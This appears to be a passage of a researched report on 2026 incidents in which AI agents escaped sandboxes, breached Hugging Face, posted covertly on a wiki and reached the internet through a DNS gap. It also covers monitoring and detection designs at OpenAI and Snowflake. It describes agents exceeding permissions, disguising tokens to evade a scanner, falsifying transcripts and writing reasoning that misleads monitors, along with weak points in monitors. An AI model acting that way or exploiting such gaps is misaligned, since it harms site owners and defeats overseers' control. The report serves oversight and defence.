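This was less clearly unauthorised access than the other cases, because DseWiki invites edits from anyone. However, the moderator's deletions showed that these posts were unwelcome, and the agents made most of them afterwards. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considers this a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputes.

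### Who was behind the posts

| Clue | What it supports | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Edits at superhuman speed | A program wrote the posts | Ordinary spam programs are just as fast |
| Intense focus on technical questions typical of AI tests | AI models in training or testing | Several developers use similar tests |
| About half of the names suggest a link to OpenAI | OpenAI's agents | Anyone can choose such a name |
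| About 98.5% of edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud | A customer of Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses | Azure has many other customers |
| OpenAI's San Francisco network first appeared among the visitors on 21 June, and editing stopped the next day | OpenAI knew about the posts and could stop them | Staff could have heard about somebody else's agents |

The visits are the strongest clue because whoever wrote the posts did not control who visited the wiki. A prankster could rent machines from Azure and choose names that mention OpenAI, but could not easily get someone at OpenAI to open an obscure German wiki.

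Researchers have good reason to distrust accounts that call themselves agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied a social network for AI agents after posts there about machine consciousness and hostility to humans had attracted worldwide attention. Li found that people were overwhelmingly behind these viral stories. The study relied on timing, because agents built with the OpenClaw framework run on a regular cycle. It measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. A hypothetical account with gaps of 29, 30, 31 and 30 minutes has a coefficient of 0.02, while one with gaps of 2, 5, 90 and 23 minutes has the same average gap but a coefficient of 1.19.

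This test would have been little use on DseWiki. The agents used more than 3,700 names for about 18,000 posts across all the sites in the report, so the average name had only about five posts, with four gaps between them. The agents also probably posted when they had something to share rather than on a fixed cycle. Even where timing is regular, it can suggest that a program is posting but not whose program it is.

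### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI confirmed that its agents "wrote to several internet sites" in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. The statement does not name the sites or give the date when OpenAI found out. In it, OpenAI writes that it considered the episode similar to examples of misalignment it had already published. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI did not immediately answer when asked what it had known and why it had waited.

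| | OpenAI's agents on DseWiki |
|---|---|
| Start | 24 May |
| First signal | 2 June for the moderator, 21 June at the latest for OpenAI |
| Recognition | Probably about 21 June, by some of OpenAI's staff |
| Containment | Apparently 22 June, though edits resumed briefly on 1 July |
| Notification | No notice to the wiki's owner reported; European Commission informed on an undisclosed date |

Seetharaman and Satter's sources say OpenAI officials learned of the posts only weeks before September and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The visits in June suggest some staff knew much earlier. Both could be true, because OpenAI's leaders had also failed to learn what staff knew about the message board on Artifactory. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

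Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the European Commission has received an incident report about the wiki but will not say when it arrived. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones. The date would therefore help show how OpenAI classified the episode at the time.

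In a letter of 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages over several weeks. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, and does not appear to have published an answer by his deadline of 24 September. Later in the letter, Blumenthal cites the researchers' view that OpenAI knew by June. If so, the company noticed after about four weeks, and its public silence for another 76 days is harder to explain.

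Stan writes that no automated monitoring caught the activity. The researchers did discover it without automated monitoring, but no one has shown that OpenAI did. OpenAI staff visited the wiki on 21 June, and an alert, a transcript or a complaint might have prompted the visit.

### Searching for the same fingerprints

Within hours of the report's publication on 4 September, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing further sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) explains that he gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the agents had used on the wiki. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which had linked at least 14 websites to likely agent activity by 10 September. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and the volunteers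 have not traced most of the sites to any company.

The most serious of these finds involve other people's access keys. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents collecting keys that people had left exposed online and using them to get data from an FBI crime statistics site. The statistics were meant for the public, but the keys belonged to other people, so this case is closer to the stray key than the posts on an open wiki are. Some of the evidence came from a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, where a log that anyone could read had recorded the agents' queries and one user's key.

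Searching by fingerprint finds only agents that resemble known ones. The names and phrases were published on 4 September and anyone could have copied them since, so later posts are weak evidence. Posts are much stronger evidence if an edit history shows they were made before publication.

Site owners can search their own logs as well. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that Wikimedia discovered the activity itself, and does not consider it a successful hack.

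### Two repositories full of stolen files

During the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents stored tools and stolen data in public repositories on Hugging Face's own site. The security company HiddenLayer catalogued two of these repositories and published its account in SC Media as sponsored content, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the attack as alarming.

This hunt seems to have begun when routine monitoring identified the repositories during the incident. The working hypothesis was that the repositories held the agents' tools and stolen data. Software searched the contents and change history of these public repositories and listed 544 objects. The company retrieved 510 of them and examined the files without running any.

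The evidence for attribution is better than for the wiki. The files include material copied from inside Hugging Face, and one tool searched for the name of the test that OpenAI's agents were taking. Hugging Face had uploaded all the files from both repositories to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. Researchers with a subscription can still download them there to check the company's claims.

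The upload times run from 17:01:52 UTC on 11 July to 01:38:36 on 12 July, a period of 8 hours and 36 minutes. The first upload came 55 minutes after the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server, and the agents gained administrator rights in several clusters during this period. This agrees with the timeline Hugging Face reconstructed from internal logs.

The files gave less evidence of the agents' purpose. They included tools for copying backups and searching a whole cloud account, which went far beyond looking for test answers. The company concluded that nothing in the files distinguished this toolkit from that of an attacker with much broader aims. Wijk and colleagues were able to find a narrower purpose by using the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI held.

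### Rules for site owners and developers

The owner of a dormant site could set an alert for bursts of edits. At DseWiki's rate of 20 edits in ten years, two edits would fall on the same day only about once in 180 years if they arrived independently. But people often correct their own edits a few minutes later, so a limit of ten a day would be more sensible than two. In the busiest week the agents made an edit every 47 seconds on average and would have passed this limit in about eight minutes. They also made about 4,000 edits outside that week, so the alert would probably have come well before 16 June.

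Such an alert does not distinguish AI agents from ordinary spam, but the owner can respond to both in the same way. On a site with two edits a year, software could automatically suspend editing with almost no disruption to legitimate users.

A developer's simplest rule is to raise an alert whenever an environment meant only for reading changes an outside website. The rule has to consider what a request does, because DseWiki's agents managed to write using their read access. A developer can also count the separate runs that visit each site. Thousands of runs researching American statistics have good reason to visit a government website but little reason to visit a German programming wiki. Finally, a developer can search public edit histories for its own outgoing addresses, which outside researchers have to guess.

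A tripwire would work here too. The developer could set up an editable wiki that no task requires and make it accessible from the test environment. Any edit by an agent would then raise an alert.

Companies that host public files could scan new uploads for their own credentials. On 11 July, agents put a working cloud credential, apparently from Hugging Face's systems, in a public repository two to three hours after it was issued at 18:01:45 UTC. A scan that recognised it immediately would have raised an alert more than an hour and a half before the agents gained administrator rights in several clusters. But the agents encrypted some of what they sent, so a simple scan could have missed other secrets.

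### Missing activity and exposed data

Public traces cover only a small part of what agents do. The repositories cover 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of a campaign that lasted some 108 hours, and only some of the agents' activity in that time passed through them. The 544 objects are also few compared with the more than 70,000 messages and files that METR (2026) counted on the agents' internal message board. Outsiders have no such total for the wiki agents, so they can't estimate what share of those agents' activity they have found. Agents that used private services, or sites that keep no edit history, may have left no traces that outsiders could find.

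Copying the evidence can also harm the victims a second time. The repositories contained 55 configuration files from Hugging Face's clusters and a database credential with no expiry date. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected party and did not publish them. However, the original files remain available to VirusTotal's subscribers, and the database credential works until someone replaces it. Researchers who publish such collections can remove keys and personal data first, and give the complete files only to the victim and to investigators who need to check the findings.

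## OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning and actions

Only an agent's developer can examine its chain of thought while it is still working, though outsiders can find what it posted on a public website. OpenAI was already monitoring some of its agents this way before other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and it has since extended the monitoring to many more.

An agent's reasoning can reveal why it took an action. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But OpenAI's earlier *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that when researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. Developers therefore risk ruining this kind of monitor if they train models against it.

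### From single actions to whole sessions

OpenAI first focused its monitoring on the coding agents its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of coding trajectories over five months. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system.

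That comes to about seven moderate alerts a day, or at most one in 20,000 trajectories if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million. A small team can investigate that many properly. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others that they might have missed. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so it is weak evidence of the monitor's recall for misbehaviour that people find hard to see.

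OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model, built for very long tasks, that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model kept trying when its sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models had given up. In one test, which used a public contest, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The contest's instructions asked for a post on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but six later record-setting entries in the contest cited it, including one submitted by an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

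In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token to retrieve other systems' private answers. The model then disguised the token over several steps and told the user it was doing this to avoid the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, as it develops, for signs that the agent is working around a restriction.

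Monitoring whole trajectories takes more computation than monitoring single actions. In a session of 200 actions, a monitor that checks each action once reads 200 actions, while one that rereads the whole session after every new action reads 20,100 in total. Rereading after every 20 actions reduces the total to 1,100, but an agent can then take up to 19 more actions after a harmful one before the next check. OpenAI doesn't say how often its monitor checks, and software can reuse some work from earlier checks, but checking less often still reduces computation and delays detection.

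The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This works well for a false alarm on an employee's coding job. It protects less well when the user wants the task finished and someone else owns the system at risk. An automated test may also have no user watching.

OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the previous safeguards had, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss is more worrying than that rating suggests, because the model had explored other machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI also warns that the model did not necessarily repeat its original behaviour in the replays, so a replay without incident could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the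 model did not misbehave.

By the time of the post, access had been back for several weeks and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Yet in the same month, its agents in ExploitGym had escaped from their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitors had not been running on those tests.

### The system OpenAI described in August

OpenAI's first change was therefore to monitor more of its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets monitoring requirements according to the model's ability and what it is doing. The strictest apply to Astra, a newer model that the company believed might have critical hacking ability.

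| Type of work | Monitoring before the incident | Requirement from August |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agents | A large majority of use | All use of Astra with tools |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Many runs of the most advanced models | All runs of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Evaluations with tools | Not the ones in the Hugging Face incident | All runs of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
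| Other internal use with tools | Not all | All use of Astra |

In its technical report eight days later, OpenAI wrote that it was still expanding the system and wanted it to eventually cover every job in which a model has tools.

The system works in stages. First, small detectors called activation classifiers examine the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). If one finds something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators check the reasoning, the tool calls and the whole sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

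The first stage must use little compute because agents produce so much text, but checking every token gives it many chances to make a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags one token in a million, it will flag about 18% of ordinary 200,000-token runs at least once. The later stages have to reject nearly all of these false alarms. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses about 20% as much compute as the agents it monitors. The share varies widely between types of work.

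OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. If the monitors identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. These teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

So staff could take an hour to stop an agent after the monitors first detect it, and detection also takes some time. At the pace of 11 July, the intruders at Hugging Face would have taken about 320 recorded actions in that hour. But the rule would still have helped on 19 July. Even if responders had taken the full hour after the 12:03 alert, they would have stopped the agents 1 hour and 40 minutes before the agents began reading OpenAI's stored secrets.

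The most important part of the new rule is that staff pause a test by default if they are unsure about an alert, and need evidence to let it continue. On 27 June, staff let a test continue after tracing an alert to it. Much of the rule's effect depends on what counts as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a port sweep is normal in a hacking test could dismiss the same alert again, unless the rules state that any activity outside the assigned target is a violation.

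The rule must also rarely page the team by mistake. A team that spends 30 minutes on each page can handle at most 48 a day. With a million runs a day, as in the earlier example, no more than about one ordinary run in 21,000 could trigger a page. The figures for coding agents suggest that this rate is possible, but hacking tests contain far more activity that looks malicious.

A person still has to act on each alert. In August, OpenAI was working on infrastructure to end an evaluation if nobody responded within a short period, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. For now, its technical report gives staff who receive an alert "the option to end" an experiment, although the same paragraph sets a stronger expectation that the experiment will be paused.

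### Would staff have had a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that if the new system had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI does not identify the activity or say when the system would have sent the page. The dated events in OpenAI's technical report allow a rough check of the claim. The breach could be dated to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first returned secrets, or to 16:07, when agents first ran a command there.

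| Possible trigger for a page | Time (UTC) | Hours before the first secrets | Hours before the first command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt package server | 8 July, 00:06 | 77 | 88 |
| Agents start a new message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 61 | 72 |
| Agents run code on a Modal customer's system | 9 July, 08:30 | 44 | 56 |
| Agents share 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 | 30 |

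The claim is plausible as far as timing goes. Paging staff about any of the first three events would have warned them more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, whichever time is used for the breach, and they would have needed only an hour of that. But a warning early enough for Hugging Face could still have been too late for the Modal customer, whose system the agents had entered by the morning of 9 July.

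The monitor probably would have flagged something, too. If it had only a 5% chance of noticing any one misbehaving agent and its errors were independent, it would notice at least one of 100 such agents with a probability of 99.4%. Its errors would not be fully independent, because most of the agents ran on the same model, but many agents were also unusually frank, which would make them very easy to catch for a monitor that reads reasoning. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then continued.

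The replay is much weaker evidence that the monitor would be useful in daily work, because OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with it. A monitor that paged staff about every run of a hacking test would also have caught the July agents, but staff would soon have started ignoring its alerts. OpenAI could estimate the false-alarm rate by running the same monitor on ordinary ExploitGym runs from before the incident, and publish how often it paged staff.

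For its retrospective review, OpenAI deliberately improved its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. It doesn't say how much of this tuning went into the version used for the replay, which makes the result harder to interpret. If much of it did, the replay in effect tested the monitor on behaviour it had been tuned to catch. A fairer check would use cases that the people tuning the monitor had not seen. METR and Redwood did not test the claim because their investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

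OpenAI reports a similar result for auto-review, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested from the incident. It can block an action, whereas paging reports it half an hour later. But blocking also means that a false alarm immediately interrupts legitimate work, and OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate for auto-review either.

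A replay also doesn't show how staff would respond to an alert. OpenAI had genuine warnings in May and June but did not stop the agents, so an earlier alert would have prevented the breach only if staff had followed the new pause rule. Staff had to apply that rule to a real escape in September.

### 20 September: quick detection, slow stop

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's incident report, describes an agent in a training run that had to identify the author of a blog post from a few biographical clues. The agent could search a stored copy of the web but was not supposed to reach the live internet. The search tool returned unrelated results, and the agent's attempts to query other search engines failed. The agent then guessed which published test the question came from, downloaded that test from the stored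 web and searched it for the answer.

When this did not settle the question, the agent tried to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's web proxy blocked the request, but the agent reached the chatbot through a gap in DNS filtering. After a trial question about the capital of France, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and four asked for ways to search or reach the web.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. It is unclear whether the agent's reasoning, its actions or its network traffic prompted the alert, so the incident tests OpenAI's monitoring as a whole rather than chain-of-thought monitoring alone.

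The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. According to Business Standard, this caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

| | OpenAI's training run, September |
|---|---|
| Start | 20 September |
| First signal | Within 15 minutes of the breach |
| Recognition | 20 September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert or soon after |
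| Containment | About two and a half hours after the acknowledgement |
| Notification | No notice to the chatbot's operator reported; press coverage by 26 September |

The alert came well within the 30-minute target, but the stop took five times as long as the 30 minutes that staff have to clear a severe alert. The stop was still faster than on 19 July, when responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, but slower than at AISI, where staff took about an hour from the alert and had no automatic stop.

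The faulty automatic stop may have slowed the human response. Reviewers who expect software to end a run have less reason to end it themselves, and they may assume that somebody has decided to allow a run that keeps going. The design OpenAI described in August could cause a similar problem. If software ends a run only when nobody answers the page, a reviewer who acknowledges the alert might cancel the shutdown while still expecting it to happen. One remedy is to make reviewers choose between stopping and continuing the run when they acknowledge an alert, and to display whether the run has ended.

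The consequences were small. The agent reached a service that was open to the public, so it broke OpenAI's rules without clearly breaking into anyone's system. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) calls the incident less severe than earlier ones. But the agent was looking for more routes to the web, and two and a half hours would have been long enough to do real damage. In July, agents had gone from their first command on a Hugging Face server to control of a whole machine in under four hours.

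The task was also easier to monitor than ExploitGym. An agent answering a research question from stored web pages has no legitimate reason to test its network connection, whereas an agent in a hacking test may have several. The failed searches and the blocked chatbot request also gave OpenAI a chance to notice before the agent got out. The monitors' success on this task is therefore weak evidence that they would distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones in a hacking test.

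In its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI apparently also assumed that detection would lead to a prompt stop, but it did not.

### Eleven days without training

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before ending the pause, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own system in further tests. It added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the agent's access, and limited DNS lookups in the environment to an approved list.

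The company also abandoned the model in that run, although its reward signal had already correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty makes an action less likely in later attempts but does not stop an agent already taking it.

Training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days for the pause, counted from the incident. The wider pause was probably somewhat shorter, because OpenAI paused the other work only after the incident. On 23 October, the company gave its account of the resumption, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

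During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's settings. They also communicated between environments that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The company fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before training resumed.

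These tests justified the pause, since the September gap was evidently not the only way out. They were less conclusive about the monitors. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while concealing their activity, but a more determined agent might have managed it. OpenAI's statement also doesn't include the share of escapes that the monitors caught. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they reported them on 22 October.

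### If the reasoning becomes less informative

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI reports lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, the model for which it also requires the most extensive monitoring.

A network sensor records a connection to an outside address whether the agent's reasoning describes the connection as theft, as a simulation or not at all. A host sensor likewise records that a program has gained administrator rights. But an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The offline monitor flagged far more of the agent's actions after staff removed the misleading reasoning.

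Suppose a reasoning monitor catches 90 of 100 cases and a network sensor catches 70. If their errors are independent, together they miss only three. If the next model's reasoning is less informative and the reasoning monitor catches only 60, the two together miss 12, compared with 40 for the monitor alone. Adding a second language model that reads the same transcript would help less, because the same misleading explanation could cause both models to miss a case.

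The sensors also have to be independent of the controls they check. A sensor that treated all DNS lookups as harmless would have missed the September escape for the same reason the filter did. Sensors can't entirely replace reasoning monitors, because in a hacking test a sensor can't show which attack the agent thought it had permission to carry out.

OpenAI is adding both kinds of sensor. Its activation classifiers also partly help, because they examine the model's internal computation and could detect a problem that its written account leaves out. OpenAI has published no accuracy figures for them.

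More generally, a chain of thought may not reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2026) that the company knows about this risk and has designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions by lying in their reasoning. This fits OpenAI's 2025 finding that penalising models for bad thoughts teaches them to conceal those thoughts.

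OpenAI is also using more rewards and penalties during training to discourage unsafe behaviour, which could make agents' reasoning less informative. The reasoning is more likely to remain informative if OpenAI penalises only what agents do. If a penalty depends on what a monitor found in the reasoning, a model can avoid it either by behaving better or by writing less about what it is doing. OpenAI has not explained in detail how far the new penalties depend on agents' reasoning. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a fall in alerts comes from better behaviour or from less revealing reasoning. Network and host records are the most direct way to check.

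## Company agents at work: Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

At most companies that use them, AI agents repair software, analyse data and manage cloud accounts, often with wide permissions that an employee gave them for good reasons. Much of this permitted work looks like an intrusion. Snowflake, the cloud data company, reviewed 610 sessions that its own detector had flagged as dangerous. It confirmed 21 as real cases and found that 561 were authorised engineering and security work.

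The sessions came from a stored sample of Snowflake's internal data. The company plans to build the detector into its Cortex AI Gateway, so it has a commercial interest in the results, though 561 mistaken flags is an unfavourable result.

### How the detector reads a session

The detector starts with the trace, the record of messages, tool calls, results and times. Before a language model reads any of it, software removes sensitive data and replaces identities with aliases. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the whole session fails. The software then converts events from different sources to one format and puts them in order.

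Snowflake splits long sessions into overlapping pieces. Suppose, with invented figures, that a session has 1,000 events and each piece holds 200, of which 50 also appear in the next piece. The detector reads seven pieces, or 1,300 events including repeats. Two events up to 50 apart always appear together in at least one piece. But if an agent finds a key at event 40 and uses it at event 700, no piece contains both. Snowflake combines the findings from all pieces into one result for the session, which helps only if at least one piece looks suspicious by itself. Long gaps do occur in practice, as when Anthropic's Mythos 5 published its malicious package well over 1,000 actions after reaching the internet.

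A triage stage selects items that deserve a closer look, and a separate adjudication stage judges them. Each event keeps its identifier throughout, so reviewers can trace a finding back to the original evidence. Reviewers must give a reason for every decision, and they add new decisions to the record without overwriting old ones.

If a model returns an error or an unreadable answer, the system records a failure instead of treating the session as harmless. OpenAI had no such warning when it lost some of its customers' audit logs.

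### A precision of 3.4%

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

The detector's precision on these sessions is 21 ÷ 610, or 3.4%. If all 28 unsettled sessions proved to be real cases, it would rise to 8.0%. Reviewers examined 29 sessions for each case they confirmed, which would take nearly five hours at ten minutes a session. They probably needed longer because they checked the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

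The authorised work included defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and telemetry analysis. Snowflake found that an agent's technique and the model's confidence in its verdict were no substitute for knowing the context. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore not have cleanly separated the 21 sessions from the 561.

The review can't establish recall, because Snowflake checked only sessions that the detector had flagged. Recall would be 75% if the detector missed seven real cases and 10% if it missed 189, and the 610 flagged sessions would look the same either way. Snowflake warns against treating its results as the accuracy to expect in daily use.

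A second detector that works differently could give a rough estimate of the first detector's recall. Suppose Snowflake searched the same data for agents that had repeatedly tried to open forbidden files, and found 14 real cases, seven of which were among the 21 the first detector found. The first detector would then have caught half of the cases in an independent sample, which suggests a recall of about 50% and a total of about 42 cases. However, two detectors tend to catch the same obvious cases, which would make the overlap too large and the recall estimate too high.

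Snowflake also mentions "98.2% accuracy" with fast decision models among its plans for the gateway. Accuracy counts every correct verdict, including those on harmless sessions, so the figure does not conflict with a precision of 3.4%. Reviewers settled 582 sessions, and a program that called all of them authorised would be right 96.4% of the time but would miss every unauthorised one.

Snowflake built the detector to find people who direct an agent towards an attack or another unauthorised goal, and says it is not a general-purpose detector of misalignment. The confirmed cases included some agents that went beyond the apparent scope of a request, but Snowflake does not say how many. A detector that looks for harmful requests will find little to flag when the request is innocent. For example, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal while researching spending on skin medicines,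 an assignment that would not have looked suspicious.

### Evidence that settles a case

An agent might list everyone with access to 400 company databases and then open two of them. The same commands could be its job in a quarterly review of permissions, or far out of bounds if its task was to correct a chart. Snowflake concluded that, before escalating a case, a reviewer should know who owns the agent, who authorised the work, what the request covered and what effect the actions had.

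An agent's owner is easiest to establish if every agent has its own identity. Identity Automation, which sells identity management, recommends this for OpenClaw agents. It says each identity should have a named, accountable person and be subject to the company's normal access rules, with its audit logs sent to the security team's monitoring system. It also says the agent should have its own storage and message channels instead of using an employee's personal accounts. The advice comes without measured results, but it addresses a problem OpenAI had when many runs shared one package-server credential. An agent that handles fifty tasks a day also needs a separate identifier for each run, or its log will mix all fifty.

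Narrow permissions mainly limit the damage an agent can do, and Frontier Model Forum recommends them for that reason. They also make detection easier. The agent that corrects charts will never be refused access if it can open all 400 databases, but if it can open only the three it needs, its first attempt to open a fourth will fail and can raise an alert. Snowflake's confirmed cases included blocked attempts of this general kind.

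The brief also discusses a stricter arrangement, in which an agent receives each permission only when a task requires it and loses it immediately afterwards. The log would then show whether and when the agent was authorised to do something. This arrangement suits recurring jobs badly, because an agent that updates a calendar from an inbox, for example, would need new permission every day.

For riskier uses, the brief suggests that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that reads a planted instruction in an email then cannot both find confidential files and send them out. Snowflake follows a similar rule from Meta where the use case permits. It enforces the rule with fixed controls because it does not consider trajectory monitoring a substitute for them.

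Records of authorisation are less developed. Frontier Model Forum describes a possible future in which agents' actions produce auditable records of inputs, reasons and approvals. But it worries that people may click through approval requests, creating only an illusion of oversight. If an employee accepts 100 requests a day, spending two seconds on each, the log will contain 100 authorisations of little value. Recording what the employee saw and how long they took to answer would help a later reviewer judge those authorisations. The brief suggests keeping human intervention for consequential, sensitive or uncertain actions, which would also leave fewer approvals to check.

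The agent must not be able to edit any of these logs. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls in their transcripts, so the agent's own account of a session is not enough. The harness or a gateway can instead write the logs to a store that the agent has no credentials for.

The log should also cover the agent's memory, the notes it carries from one task to the next. According to the brief, false or planted information can stay in memory and influence an agent long after its source is gone. An unauthorised action in October might stem from a web page the agent read in August, and an investigator would struggle to explain it without a record of what the agent stored and where that information came from.

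The Frontier Model Forum treats security as a responsibility that developers, deployers, toolmakers and users share. It makes the deployer, usually the company using the agents, responsible for sandboxes, access limits, monitoring for anomalies and, where appropriate, audit logs. The model's developer sees the text that passes through the model, but not the company's tickets, approvals or internal permissions.

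### What zero data retention removes

Many companies do not want a model's developer to keep their prompts and the model's responses. When customers use OpenAI's models through the API, OpenAI by default keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days. These logs may include prompts and responses. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither after processing a request.

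They have good reasons for wanting this, since attackers can steal stored data and courts can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a news article with commentary, reports that the court in the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never kept their data.

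Zero retention makes it harder to notice patterns. OpenAI's earlier safety checks for these customers examined each interaction separately. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation on its own could come from a defender. The problem also appears only in the sequence when an agent keeps working after a user has told it to stop.

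Snowflake's detector may have a similar blind spot. Its aliases last for a single session and it reports findings session by session, so a model that reads two sessions probably can't tell that they involve the same person.

The developer cannot review past sessions without stored text, and 30 days of it would often be too little. OpenAI documented the Medicare intrusion 54 days after it happened, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. Both companies were searching records of their own agents, which they had kept for longer than 30 days. A 30-day window is better suited to connecting recent sessions than to reviewing old ones.

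The customer may keep its own records for as long as it likes, because zero retention restricts only the developer. A company that runs its own harness already has the trajectories if it saves them. If it uses OpenAI's hosted containers to run commands, it has to copy out what it needs before they expire, because OpenAI then deletes their contents. OpenAI's hosted agents service does not qualify for zero retention and keeps an agent's state until somebody deletes it. Companies that insist on zero retention therefore have to run more of the agent themselves, which also lets them keep the evidence.

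### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic at first decided that its most capable models were too risky for zero retention. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it began on 9 June 2026 to keep all prompts and outputs of Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days on every platform that offers them. It ruled out zero retention in any workspace with access to these models. Anthropic reviewed the data automatically by default and could keep it for longer during a safety investigation. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, approved reviewers could read flagged content through a process that logged their access, and Anthropic could keep that content for up to two years.

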